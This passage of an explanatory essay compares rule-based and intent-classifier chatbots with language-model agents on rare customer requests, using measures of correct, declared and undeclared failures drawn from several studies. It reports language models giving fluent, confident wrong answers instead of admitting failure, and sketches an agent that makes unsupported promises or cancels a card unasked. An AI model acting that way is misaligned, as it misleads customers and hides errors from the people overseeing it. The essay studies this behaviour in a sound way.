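# Do language models handle rare requests better than older chatbots, or do they hide their failures?

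## What do the two sides claim, and how can the claims be compared?

A customer-service chatbot answers customers' messages and does simple jobs for them, such as blocking a bank card or tracking a parcel. For years, companies built these bots from hand-written rules or around an intent classifier, a model that assigns each message one label from a fixed list. Each label led to a scripted response or action. A message that fitted no label got a fallback, either a stock reply such as "I don't understand" or a handover to an employee. Newer bots run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and these bots reply to almost any message.

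The change from older chatbots to language models matters most for unusual requests. A few common kinds of request, called the head, account for much of a bot's traffic. The long tail is the many kinds that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share. Older bots often failed on the long tail, and their failures were obvious. People who build and study language models disagree about whether correct answers or unnoticed, confident errors have replaced those failures. Both sides can be right, because how often a system answers correctly and how often its errors go unnoticed are separate quantities.

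### One request, three systems

In an invented example, a customer writes to a bank, "I left my card in a taxi and the driver has offered to post it back. Should I still block it?" The bank's policy is to freeze the card at once, which the customer can undo, and to cancel it only if it has not arrived within a week.

A rule-based bot works from a list of patterns and scripted replies. In a December 2025 article from The Verge, republished by Digitpatrox, Mark Riedl, a professor of interactive computing at Georgia Tech, described the older voice assistants as "template matchers" that look for a keyword and then expect a few more details. In the bank's bot, one rule might send the instructions for cancelling a card whenever a message contains both "block" and "card". The taxi message contains both, so the customer receives instructions for the wrong procedure, with no sign of an error. If she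 had written "stop it" instead of "block it", no rule would have matched and the bot would have replied that it did not understand.

So even the simplest design can fail without showing it. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, depended on this. According to the textbook chapter *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, chose a school of therapy in which the therapist reflects the patient's statements back, because such a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. When a patient typed that men are all alike, ELIZA replied "In what way", which looked like interest even though the program understood nothing.

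An intent classifier matches requests by learned similarity instead of keywords. Developers list the intents they expect and supply example sentences for each, such as "Where is my package?" and "Track my order" for an online shop's "TrackOrder" intent. *KumbhDoot* (2026), a design for a public assistant at mass gatherings, for example, stores about 520 example queries in English, Hindi and Marathi as vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning), each labelled with one of 26 intents. The router converts a new query to a vector, computes its dot product with every stored vector, and copies the label of the example with the largest result. That dot product also serves as a confidence score. Simpler classifiers compare only words, so one with "yes" among its examples will miss "of course", according to the documentation of the BESSER Agentic Framework's *Intent classification* module.

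The designer can then set a threshold on the score. BMO, a Canadian bank, launched its BMO Assist bot in late 2023, and according to UX Content Collective the bot suppressed any answer whose match score was under 50%. It had an intent for locking a card, but some customers who phrased the request differently still got "I didn't understand." The taxi message might score 44% for locking a card and 38% for reporting a lost one, so the customer would get the fallback. If the designer lowered the threshold to 40%, she would get the card-locking script, which might not be what she needs. A higher threshold makes the bot withhold more answers, including some correct ones.

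Developers could add an intent for cards in taxis, and they do add intents, up to a point. Rasa's *It's about time we get rid of intents* (2019), a post from a company that makes chatbot software, describes a bot for offsetting carbon emissions. The bot had an intent for "do you take a cut from the offsets I buy?", and then somebody asked who collects the money. With every odd message like this, developers must decide whether it fits an existing intent or needs a new one, and rare messages don't supply enough examples to train on. Manning's *Improving weak understanding for traditional AI*, a chapter of a practitioners' handbook, therefore advises teams to agree on a minimum amount of data for a new intent and to leave the remaining topics to fallbacks, human staff, search or a language model. Giving a rare request the fallback is thus partly a budget decision. It also happens because a classifier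 can output only the labels it trained on, as *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) points out.

A language-model agent with tools has no such list. Its developers start with a model that has gone through broad pretraining, which is training on a very large and varied body of text before the model is adapted to a particular job, and then write instructions in ordinary language. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a bank's agent whose instructions cover its role, standards of behaviour, order of questions and prohibitions, and incorporate the bank's internal policies. The agent questions the customer over several turns and classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive.

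Tools are functions that the model can call by writing out a request in a set format. On the taxi message, the model might first write a search query for the bank's help articles. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. The model then asks whether the customer wants the card frozen, calls the freeze function and tells her what to do in a week, even though no developer planned for a message about a taxi.

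Any of those steps can go wrong, especially when the search finds nothing. In *HoosierHelp* (2026), a test of agents that help people find social services, a good agent notices that no resource matches, asks the user whether one particular condition could be relaxed, and changes only that condition. Many agents instead stopped at the empty result, widened the search too far, or lost conditions that the user had already given. An agent that stops at least fails openly, whereas one that widens the search too far confidently recommends the wrong service. In the taxi case, the corresponding error would be a friendly assurance that the bank covers all charges while a card is in the post, with no article to support it.

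Real products often mix the three designs. *KumbhDoot* first checks each query against a list of emergency phrases and handles any matches with rules. It routes the rest by intent and uses its full language-model system only for queries that look complex. Manning's authors suggest letting a language model write a short sympathetic greeting before a fixed, approved answer. A comparison of "old" and "new" bots therefore compares two particular configurations, and its result may not apply to another pair.

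### The case that pretraining has covered the tail

Botpress, which sells a platform for building language-model agents, makes one of the strongest versions of the optimistic claim. In a post, it says it deliberately left intent classifiers out of its product. It argues that extensive pretraining already gives a language model a grasp of context, nuance and intent, so developers don't need to supply examples or retrain the model for a new topic. Typos, colloquial expressions and half-finished sentences trip up classifiers, but Botpress says they cause a language model little trouble. It attributes the survival of classifiers to other vendors' investment in old technology. Botpress also has a clear commercial interest in the question, and it offers no measurements.

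Alan Nichol's views are more interesting because he co-founded Rasa, which sold intent-based software for years. A PyData conference biography, *Alan Nichol* (2024), credits him with popularising bots that don't use intents. In its 2019 post, Rasa complained about the endless "sorry, I didn't get that" replies and predicted that advanced teams would drop intents by the end of 2020. But it rejected generating replies with a large pretrained model, because it thought a company's critical systems should be deterministic and testable.

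Rasa had changed its mind about language models by the time it published *Breaking Free from Intents* (2023). The post's main example is a bank bot that directs a customer to a branch and receives the reply "I have a broken leg". An intent classifier would treat this as a medical matter and almost certainly trigger the fallback. Rasa's new component used the text of the whole conversation and offered an alternative to the visit. Rasa then replaced the broken leg with other reasons for not coming. The component handled 3 of 6 cases correctly with no training examples and 5 of 6 with one.

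Six cases from the product's maker can illustrate its claims but hardly test them. The post also claims that the component "does not hallucinate" (invent false statements), and in the post's examples developers supply the responses from which the component chooses. This prevents invented text, but the component can still choose wrongly and give a customer an approved answer to a question she didn't ask. Nichol later took a more guarded position. In *From NLP to LLMs* (2025), a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), he recommends language models for the conversation and inflexible business logic alongside them.

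Academic researchers make narrower versions of the claim. *Situated Understanding of Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) reports a four-week study in which researchers connected ChatGPT to Amazon's Alexa for the second half. They did so partly because ordinary speech assistants can't handle older people's pauses, repetitions and broken syntax, which language models show promise in interpreting. Rodrigues and Vas think it is an overclaim that language models can simply replace classifiers, but they credit a language model's "world knowledge" with helping it recognise an out-of-scope request, one that matches nothing the system was built to handle. If they are right, a language model might be better than a classifier at reporting its failures as well as avoiding them, which is the opposite of what the sceptics expect.

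### The case that the failures went underground

*Fallback intent*, a glossary entry by the vendor Fini, warns that a customer-service agent built on a language model "will rarely announce that it did not understand" and will write something fluent whether or not the company's documents support it. Fini recommends a grounding check, which tests whether the passages that the search returned back up the answer. When none of them does, the agent should admit it and hand the case over.

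Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) make the best-known research case that newer models hide their failures, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM) on addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text editing, each in 15 phrasings. They classed every reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant, where avoidant covers refusals, hedges and output that doesn't answer the question. Larger models and models tuned to follow instructions were correct more often. They also avoided far less (avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4), but plausible wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. Wout Schellaert said in the press release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that "user supervision to correct errors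 is not the solution", because people rely on the models too much and fail to recognise the errors.

This study supports the sceptics less directly than its title suggests. Its newest model dates from 2023, and it excludes systems that use tools or elaborate reasoning. More important, it compares newer models with early language models, which often rambled and gave no answer. That rambling was not a deliberate safeguard like BMO's fallback. The study does establish that better accuracy and fewer admissions of failure can occur in the same models.

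Two papers give reasons to expect hidden failures. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Chakrabarti (2026) reports in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that, in models of up to 14 billion parameters, a growing part of the error does not show up in the model's own uncertainty. Riedl holds both positions. He told The Verge that language models "understand a lot more", and that the same openness to arbitrary ways of talking exposes them to mistakes of interpretation.

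### Counting three outcomes

To compare the claims one has to stop scoring replies as simply right or wrong. Sort the requests into frequency bands, from the most common kinds to the rarest, and call a band b. Each request in it ends in one of three ways:

- a correct outcome, with share c_b;
- a declared failure, with share d_b: the system itself signals that it failed, by a fallback, a refusal, an admission that it does not know or a handover;
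- an undeclared error, with share u_b: a wrong answer or action that the system presents as correct.

These shares cover every case, so c_b + d_b + u_b = 1. If the bot asks a clarifying question, the scorer waits until the end of the exchange to record the outcome. If the bot properly passes an out-of-scope request to an employee, the scorer counts a declared failure, even though handing the request over is the best result available.

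The optimists predict flattening, which means that the gap in c between head and tail shrinks. The gap would also shrink if the head got worse, so one should look at both values. The sceptics predict hiding, which can mean a rise in either of two quantities. The first is the hidden share, u/(d + u), which is undeclared errors as a fraction of all failures. The second is the total of undeclared errors, which is the sum of p_b × u_b over all bands, where p_b is the band's share of traffic.

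An invented example shows how far apart these can lie. Here are 1,000 tail requests with an old bot and a new one:

| | Old bot | New bot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 800 |
| Declared failures | 450 | 50 |
| Undeclared errors | 150 | 150 |
| Hidden share of failures | 25% | 75% |
| Wrong answers among answers given | 27% | 16% |

Correctness doubles. The share of failures that go undeclared triples, from 150 out of 600 to 150 out of 200, but the number of undeclared failures stays the same. An optimist and a sceptic could use this table to write opposing headlines, both true, even if they agreed about every conversation.

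Failures make up 1 − c of the requests, so u equals the hidden share times (1 − c). The new bot cuts failures from 60% to 20%, a factor of three, so undeclared errors increase only if the hidden share more than triples. If the hidden share had risen by a smaller factor, there would have been fewer undeclared errors.

The last row of the table shows the customer's point of view. A customer sees only an answer and has to decide whether to trust it. The old bot got 150 of its 550 answers wrong, and the new one got 150 of 950 wrong. She therefore has more reason to trust an answer from the new bot, even though an employee who reviews the failures will find that most of them are no longer labelled.

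Suppose common requests, the head, make up 70% of traffic. On these, the old bot scores 92% correct, 5% declared and 3% undeclared, and the new one scores 94%, 1% and 5%. The gap in correctness between head and tail falls from 52 points to 14, a clear case of flattening. But undeclared errors across all traffic rise from 6.6% (0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 15%) to 8% (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15%). The whole increase comes from common requests, where few people would think to look for it.

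The requests people send can also change. Zhou and colleagues note that once models could add 50-digit numbers, people might start to use them as calculators and only then run into their failures on easy sums. Similarly, a bot that can handle odd requests may attract more of them, so its total of undeclared errors can grow even if it does no worse in any band. A fair comparison therefore gives both bots the same requests.

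Published measures come close to this scheme, but they rarely split the results by frequency. Zhou and colleagues' ratio of incorrect answers to incorrect plus avoidant answers is the same as the hidden share. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a companion page to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini was right 24% of the time, abstained (declined to answer) 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the figures were 22%, 52% and 26%. The two models have similar accuracy, but the hidden share is about 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

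*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 benchmark of factual recall, reports a "hallucination rate" that divides incorrect answers by all answers that were not fully correct. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. The rate doesn't measure how much a model gets right, since a system that declined nearly every question could match it. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is correct minus incorrect answers, so about 22% of its answers were wrong, and these undeclared failures make up roughly two thirds of all its failures. Even among 2026's strongest models, the most accurate one is not the one that most often discloses its failures.

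### Undeclared errors, undetected errors and their cost

Someone may still discover an undeclared error. The customer may find that the card she meant to freeze has been permanently cancelled, an employee may read the transcript, or a nightly check may find an account that doesn't match its record. An undetected error is an undeclared error that no user, employee or automatic check catches within a stated period, such as 30 days. The definition needs a stated period because some errors are discovered only after months, and without one they would change from undetected to detected when someone found them.

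In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis and colleagues (2004) draw the same distinction between signaled failures, in which the system detects the loss of service and warns the user, and unsignaled ones. They add that people may recognise a failure only afterwards, for instance through its consequences. They also list false alarms, in which the system signals a failure that has not occurred. BMO's bot came close to a false alarm when it identified the right intent but sent the fallback anyway.

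The distinction could change the conclusion about the invented bots. Both made 150 undeclared errors. Suppose the old bot's errors were mostly scripts on a plainly different subject, and customers noticed 120 of them within the month. Suppose also that the new bot's errors fit the question, and customers noticed only 60. Undetected errors would then have risen from 30 to 90, even though the table's values of c, d and u for undeclared errors would not change. Testing whether people find fluent errors harder to spot would take an experiment, because the three shares cannot show it.

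The severity of failures matters too. Avizienis and colleagues grade failures from minor, where the harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic, where the harm is orders of magnitude greater. Engineers generally set a maximum acceptable probability for each level. When an older chatbot picks the wrong script, the customer still gets text that somebody at the bank approved. A language model agent can promise a refund that the bank doesn't offer, or cancel the card while the customer is still asking about it.

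Declared failures also cost money, as when BMO's fallbacks led to calls to its contact centre. If each declared failure costs one unit and a correct outcome costs zero, the new bot in the example saves 400 units per 1,000 tail requests by having fewer declared failures. If both bots make 150 undeclared errors, that saving disappears when the new bot's errors cost about 2.7 units more on average than the old bot's. A difference that large seems unlikely for wrong opening hours, but one false assurance about who pays for a stolen card could cancel the savings from several thousand requests.

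## Do intent classifiers fail more openly than language models on the same requests?

Older chatbots also hid many of their failures, though the complaint that language models hide theirs implies otherwise. A failure is easy to see when the bot sends a fallback reply, but a classifier sends one only when an added safeguard withholds its first choice. Researchers who measured those safeguards found that they missed many failures. Figures from a direct comparison in August 2026 imply that a good classifier made more undeclared errors than a small language model on the same 5,500 requests. The language model makes more when the bot supports nearly all the requests.

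### Why a classifier always has an answer

An intent classifier works out a score for every label on its list and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The usual conversion is the softmax function, which gives label i the share

e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n)),

where z_i is the label's score and n is the number of labels. The bot acts on the label with the largest share. No part of the 100% stands for "none of these", so a question about the weather, sent to a bank's bot, comes out with a banking label like everything else.

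A confidence threshold catches such a message when several labels come out about equally likely. It works much less well when every label fits badly but one fits slightly better than the others, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In an invented example with three labels, an ordinary request to lock a card might score 6, 3 and 3, which gives the first label a share of 91%. An odd request might score 1, −2 and −2. Its scores are much lower, but the gaps are the same, so the first label's share is again 91% and no threshold on it can separate the two requests.

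### Non-understandings and misunderstandings

In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) distinguish two kinds of error in telephone systems. A non-understanding occurs when the system gets no interpretation of what the caller said, and a misunderstanding occurs when it gets a wrong one. The software always registers a non-understanding because it has nothing to act on, but it records a misunderstanding the same way as a success.

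The definitions apply to the system's final interpretation, not to individual words. In an example from *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007), the speech recogniser drops "until" from "until two p.m.", but the system still gets the right time because it has just asked when the booking should end. A non-understanding corresponds to a declared failure, and a misunderstanding becomes an undeclared error if the system acts on it.

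Bohus and Rudnicky had 46 people book conference rooms by phone through RoomLine, a 2005 system that had a rejection threshold and could not generate its own text. Over 8,278 turns, 17.0% were non-understandings and 13.5% were misunderstandings, which came without any signal. Misunderstandings therefore made up about 44% of the failures (13.5 out of 30.5), which casts doubt on the premise that older systems fail visibly.

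RoomLine's errors are only partly comparable to those in typed chat, though, because speech recognition caused 62% of the non-understandings and 77% of the misunderstandings. The rest look more like the rare requests that chatbots struggle with. For example, callers asked for a room on "Monday or Tuesday", which the system couldn't handle, or said "erase reservation" when its grammar had only "cancel" and "delete".

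The usefulness of admitting a failure also depends on what the system does next. RoomLine had ten ways to respond when it didn't understand a caller, and in half of the study it chose among them at random. When it moved on to a different question, it understood the caller's next turn 64% of the time. Asking the caller to repeat, as the stock apology does, was among the least effective responses, at 34%.

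Bohus and Rudnicky then estimated what each kind of failure cost. They fitted a logistic regression, which relates the odds of completing the booking to the fraction of turns that went wrong:

log-odds of success = 5.28 − 7.41 × N − 16.62 × M,

where N is the fraction of non-understood turns and M the fraction of misunderstood ones. By this formula, a caller with 10% of each has about a 95% chance of success. If non-understandings rise to 30%, the chance falls to 80%. If misunderstandings rise to 30% instead, it falls to 39%. The ratio of the two coefficients is 2.24, close to the field's rule of thumb that a misunderstanding costs twice as much as a non-understanding. Both coefficients have sizeable standard errors (2.09 and 2.74), so the ratio is rough, and other tasks will have other ratios.

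### Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

RoomLine's rejection threshold raised the share of non-understandings from 10.1% of turns to 17.2%. About 40% of the rejected turns were false rejections, in which the system had interpreted the caller correctly but discarded the result. The threshold therefore rejected about seven of every 100 turns, of which about four were misunderstandings and three were correct interpretations.

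Designers often pick the threshold by feel. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, propose estimating the cost of each error from recorded dialogues and then choosing the threshold that makes the total cost smallest. Written out, the designer looks for the threshold t that minimises

C_M × M(t) + C_F × F(t),

where M(t) is the number of misunderstandings that get through at that threshold, F(t) is the number of false rejections, and C_M and C_F are the costs of one of each. As the threshold rises, M(t) falls and F(t) grows.

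Suppose the bot's score is an accurate probability, p, that its label is right. Acting on the label then does (1 − p) × C_M harm on average, and withholding it does p × C_F, so under this rule the bot should act when p is greater than C_M / (C_M + C_F). If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, which is where BMO set its banking bot. If a misunderstanding is 2.24 times as harmful as a false rejection, the threshold is 69%, and if it is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%. BMO's setting would make sense under this rule only if sending the wrong script did no more harm than a needless "I didn't understand".

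How serious an error is also changes during a conversation, so the method sets a separate threshold for each state of the dialogue. Bohus reports that the experiments supported this. For example, a bank's bot could act on an uncertain guess that a customer wants its opening hours, but require near certainty before it cancels a card.

### What classifiers caught in 2019

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, tested how well the classifiers of the time rejected requests that matched none of their intents. They paid online workers to write 22,500 short requests, 150 for each of 150 intents, in ten areas that ranged from banking to cooking. They added 1,200 out-of-scope requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Only about 69% of the messages that workers wrote to be out of scope fell outside all 150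 intents. The dataset, now known as CLINC150, became a standard test.

Three measures appear in almost every study that uses it. Recall is the fraction of out-of-scope requests that the system flags as out of scope. Precision is the fraction of flagged requests that are out of scope. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Larson and colleagues reported recall because a missed out-of-scope request gets a completely wrong response, whereas a needless fallback at least prompts the user to try again.

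Larson and colleagues tried several ways of letting a classifier reject a message. One was to add an out-of-scope label to the 150 supported intents and train it on 100 examples. Another was to reject any message for which the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. With the extra label, Google's DialogFlow, a commercial platform for building bots, chose the right intent for 91.7% of supported requests but caught only 14.0% of out-of-scope ones. With a threshold, it caught 26.7%. BERT, a pretrained model that the researchers trained further on the 150 intents, got 96.9% of supported requests right with the extra label and caught 40.3% of out-of-scope ones. With a threshold, it caught 52.3%. A third method, which used one classifier to decide whether a request was in scope and another to pick the intent, did no better. The highest share of out-of-scope requests caught in any configuration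 was 66.0%, by Rasa's software after it was given 250 out-of-scope examples.

The classifiers of 2019 gave a wrong label to at least a third of out-of-scope requests, and often to most of them. Thresholds were also erratic. Rasa's caught 31.2% of these requests when every intent had 100 training examples, but none when some intents had only 25. A long tail of requests produces this kind of uneven data.

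Some of this came from tuning. Larson and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise a score across all the intents, counting out-of-scope as one of them. A designer who weighed errors by how much harm they do, as Bohus and Rudnicky recommend, would probably have set the thresholds higher, which would have caught more out-of-scope requests but also sent more needless fallbacks.

### A classifier and a language model on the same requests

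Rodrigues and Vas repeated the CLINC150 test with a language model alongside the classifiers. Their strongest classifier was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on 15,250 labelled requests, 250 of them out of scope. They also tested a simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs, which is probably closer to what many older bots used. The language model, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, was given the list of intents and permission to answer "out of scope", but no examples (a zero-shot test).

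| CLINC150 | Word-count classifier | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported requests labelled correctly | 90.7% | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Out-of-scope recall | 36.4% | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Out-of-scope F1 | 51.7 | 73.0 | 85.0 |

RoBERTa was better at classifying supported requests, but Claude was much better at detecting out-of-scope requests, which match no supported intent. Over all 5,500 test requests they nearly tied, with RoBERTa at 89.1% and Claude at 88.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.4 points in Claude's favour to 1.7 in RoBERTa's. RoBERTa's results were almost the same as those of BERT in 2019, which detected 59.2% of out-of-scope requests when it had 250 examples of them.

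ATIS, an older collection of questions about flights, gave a different result. RoBERTa labelled 95.9% of the 893 test messages correctly and Claude 84.1%. About 71% of the messages have the same intent, a plain request for a flight, so accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare intents. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each intent, so rare intents count as much as common ones. RoBERTa's macro-F1 was 63.1 and Claude's was 42.4, while the word-count classifier had the highest, 68.0.

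This result counts against the view that language models handle rare requests better, but the test is unusual. Many of the rare labels in ATIS are compounds, such as a flight request combined with a fare request, and Claude often returned a sensible combination that didn't match the official label. Rodrigues and Vas expect that a few examples in the prompt would narrow the gap. Only about 260 test messages fall outside the main intent, so a few of them can change the macro-F1 considerably. ATIS also has no out-of-scope requests, so it can't test whether either system would flag a request it couldn't handle. If the bot acted on every label, the error rates imply about 37 unflagged errors for RoBERTa and 142 for Claude. A program could catch some of Claude's by checking each label against the official list.

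Rodrigues and Vas also tested how bots handle a set of intents they have never seen. They split the 150 intents into two sets of 75, as if for two different apps, and trained RoBERTa on the first set only. It labelled 96.8% of the first app's requests correctly and 0% of the second's. Claude was given the list of intents for the app being tested, and scored 94.3% on the first app and 93.9% on the second.

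The classifier scored 0% because its list of labels is fixed, and any competent team would retrain it before launch. The test is more informative about the period after a company has added a service but before anyone has updated the bot. Without a rejection mechanism, the bot then gives every request for the new service a confident label for something else. The result applies only to classifiers with a fixed set of outputs. A bot that compares messages with stored examples can recognize a new intent as soon as somebody adds a few examples of it. In the CLINC150 test, a classifier of this kind with five examples per intent reached 64.2% accuracy, so the approach works, but far less well than Claude did with no examples.

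In a smaller experiment simulating phone calls, Rodrigues and Vas turned 120 requests into speech, added noise, and ran the recordings through speech recognition. At the loudest noise level, where the recogniser got about 29% of words wrong, Claude labelled 92.5% of the requests correctly and the word-count classifier 80.0%. On clean recordings, Claude labelled 98.3% correctly and the classifier 92.5%. They didn't run RoBERTa on the recordings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger classifier would also have handled the noise well.

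### How many of the errors were undeclared?

Rodrigues and Vas don't report undeclared errors, but we can calculate them from their published figures. The test has 4,500 supported requests and 1,000 out-of-scope ones. RoBERTa's recall of 58.1% means it flagged 581 of the out-of-scope requests and gave the other 419 a wrong intent. An F1 of 73.0 with that recall implies a precision of about 98%, so it flagged roughly 592 requests in all, about 11 of which were supported. It got 4% of the supported requests wrong, which is 180. If 11 of them went to the fallback, the other 169 received the wrong intent. Adding these to the 419 gives 588 undeclared errors.

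The same steps for Claude give 144 missed out-of-scope requests, about 158 supported requests sent to the fallback and 328 given the wrong intent. The missed requests and wrong intents add up to 472 undeclared errors. As a check, these counts reproduce the overall accuracies of 89.1% and 88.5%. The table gives all the derived counts, using the earlier definition of hidden share.

| Derived from 5,500 requests | Word-count classifier | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
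|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, correct | 4,082 | 4,320 | 4,014 |
| Supported, sent to fallback | 44 | 11 | 158 |
| Supported, wrong intent | 374 | 169 | 328 |
| Out of scope, sent to fallback | 364 | 581 | 856 |
| Out of scope, given an intent | 636 | 419 | 144 |
| Undeclared errors | 1,010 | 588 | 472 |
| Hidden share of failures | 71% | 50% | 32% |

On this test, the oldest kind of system hid most of its failures and the language model hid the fewest, which is the opposite of what the sceptics would predict. RoBERTa made few mistakes on supported requests, but it declared only 11 of the 180 it made.

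The totals depend on the mix of requests, however. RoBERTa made an undeclared error on 3.8% of supported requests and 41.9% of out-of-scope ones. For Claude the rates were 7.3% and 14.4%. If s is the out-of-scope share of traffic, the two systems make equally many when

3.8% × (1 − s) + 41.9% × s = 7.3% × (1 − s) + 14.4% × s,

which gives s of about 11%. Below that share RoBERTa makes fewer undeclared errors, and above it Claude does. With 5% out-of-scope traffic, the totals are 5.7% of all requests for RoBERTa and 7.6% for Claude. With 30%, they are 15.2% and 9.4%. CLINC150's own share is 18%, so its designers' choice of how many out-of-scope requests to include settles which system looks more honest.

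Claude's needless fallbacks also matter, because it turned away 158 supported requests and RoBERTa turned away only 11. If an undeclared error is 2.24 times as harmful as a needless fallback, as the RoomLine ratio would suggest, and a correct handover does no harm, the break-even share rises from 11% to about 15%.

Only a working bot's logs can show which side of that line it falls on, and the share of out-of-scope messages probably differs a lot between bots. In one public test set drawn from a live chatbot for online gaming, about 68% of the messages were out of scope. A mature bot with a narrow job and a menu of suggested questions might get very few.

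### How far the comparison reaches

Both systems only had to choose a label. In a real bot with scripted replies, a correct label leads to an approved answer. A language model that also writes the answer can choose the right label and still answer wrongly, and a labelling test would not detect the tendency, which comes from its training, to answer beyond its knowledge. Claude labelled 4,014 supported requests correctly and made 116 fewer undeclared errors than RoBERTa. If Claude wrote its own replies and got more than about 2.9% of those 4,014 wrong without saying so, it would lose that advantage, assuming that the scripts are always right.

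The prompt gave Claude "out of scope" as an explicit option. Many deployed prompts probably don't, and without it a language model that picks from a list has to choose a supported intent, just as a classifier without that option does. RoBERTa ran at a single setting, with out-of-scope as an extra label and no adjustable threshold. A fairer test would make RoBERTa stricter until it also sent 158 supported requests to the fallback, and then compare how many unsupported requests each system still missed. Rodrigues and Vas don't report that comparison, so part of the gap may come from how each system balanced rejecting supported requests against accepting unsupported ones.

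CLINC150 also has 30 test requests for every intent, whether it is checking a balance or asking how long rice keeps in the fridge, so the results can't show how either system does on requests that are rare in real traffic. ATIS is skewed in the way real traffic is, and the language model did worse there. The study covers only one small language model, so it doesn't show how a larger one would score.

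### Two kinds of system that miss different requests

Other results are less favorable to language models. In *Prompting for the Unknown*, a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt compared four openly available language models of 8 to 70 billion parameters with three classifiers designed to learn from few examples. They used CLINC150 and two similar collections, with five training examples per intent. They removed whole intents at random and treated requests for those intents as unknown, rather than using CLINC150's own out-of-scope requests.

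They took a majority vote within each group and compared the votes. On requests with a known intent, the two groups tended to fail together, with a correlation of 0.50 between their errors. On unknown requests the correlation was only 0.14:

| Unknown requests | Language models right | Language models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers right | 19.4% | 18.6% |
| Classifiers wrong | 22.6% | 39.4% |

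In total across the rows and columns, the language models recognised 42% of the unknown requests, slightly more than the classifiers' 38% but far below the 85.6% that Claude reached on CLINC150. The two tests used different models and different requests. An intent removed from a list of 77 banking intents still has close neighbours on the list, so a request for it, like the one from the customer whose card is in a taxi, looks very much like something the bot can do. A question about sports teams is probably much easier to reject.

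The wording of the prompt also changed how often the language models declared a failure. When Grote and colleagues asked the models to classify a message and answer "unknown" if unsure, precision was higher. When they asked directly whether the message was an outlier, the models caught more of the unknown requests but raised more false alarms. Prompt wording thus partly serves as a classifier's threshold does, though a designer can't set it to a chosen value.

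The two groups miss different requests, so a disagreement between them is a useful warning. Grote and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person, although they didn't test this. In their data, one group was right and the other wrong on 10% of known requests and 41% of unknown ones, so staff would have to handle at least that many. This approach could still miss many of the 39% that both groups got wrong, since both may have given the same wrong label.

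Running both systems on every message is slow. In Rodrigues and Vas's measurements, RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds per request and Claude took about a second. Most hybrids therefore let a classifier handle the messages it is confident about and pass only the rest to a language model. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, built one around a classifier that already handled tens of thousands of interactions a day. A separate score estimates how much each message differs from the training data. If the score passes a threshold, a language model with 8 billion parameters receives descriptions of the classifier's three most likely intents and either picks one or declares the message out of scope. If the right intent isn't among the three, the model can still declare a failure instead of letting a wrong answer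 through.

Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned the language model to detect out-of-scope requests without using real out-of-scope examples. They paired ordinary requests with lists of intents that left out the right one, and trained the model to answer "out of scope". In a test on 6,492 real user messages from the company's own system, all sent to the language model, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so roughly half of the messages it flagged were ones the system could have handled. Without fine-tuning, sending more messages to the language model made the overall results worse. On this evidence, general-purpose language models don't automatically detect out-of-scope requests well.

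A hybrid that sends the classifier's uncertain messages to a language model can hide failures that the classifier alone would have flagged. The classifier is least confident about messages that may be out of scope, so those messages go to the language model. If the language model tends to match them to a known intent anyway, the user gets a wrong label instead of a fallback. Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, tested this kind of hybrid on conversations between several people. In a small set of dialogues with a hospital's receptionist robot, routing uncertain messages to a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lowered out-of-scope F1 from 40.7 to 33.3. When they also limited the possible intents to the classifier's best candidates, F1 rose to 45.0.

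The shorter list didn't help much on a larger set from television shows, which had 30 intents. BERT alone had an out-of-scope F1 of 49.4, better than any of the language models alone, but it got only 10.5% of the supported messages right, apparently because it rejected most of them. With DeepSeek-R1 behind it, the hybrid got 41.4% of supported messages right, but its out-of-scope F1 fell to 28.5. Castillo-López and colleagues had expected a fall, since routing takes the messages most likely to be out of scope away from BERT. Meanwhile, F1 averaged across all the labels rose from 16.7 to 35.1, so a team that watched only the average would have seen a large improvement.

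## Does broad pretraining make rare requests as easy as common ones?
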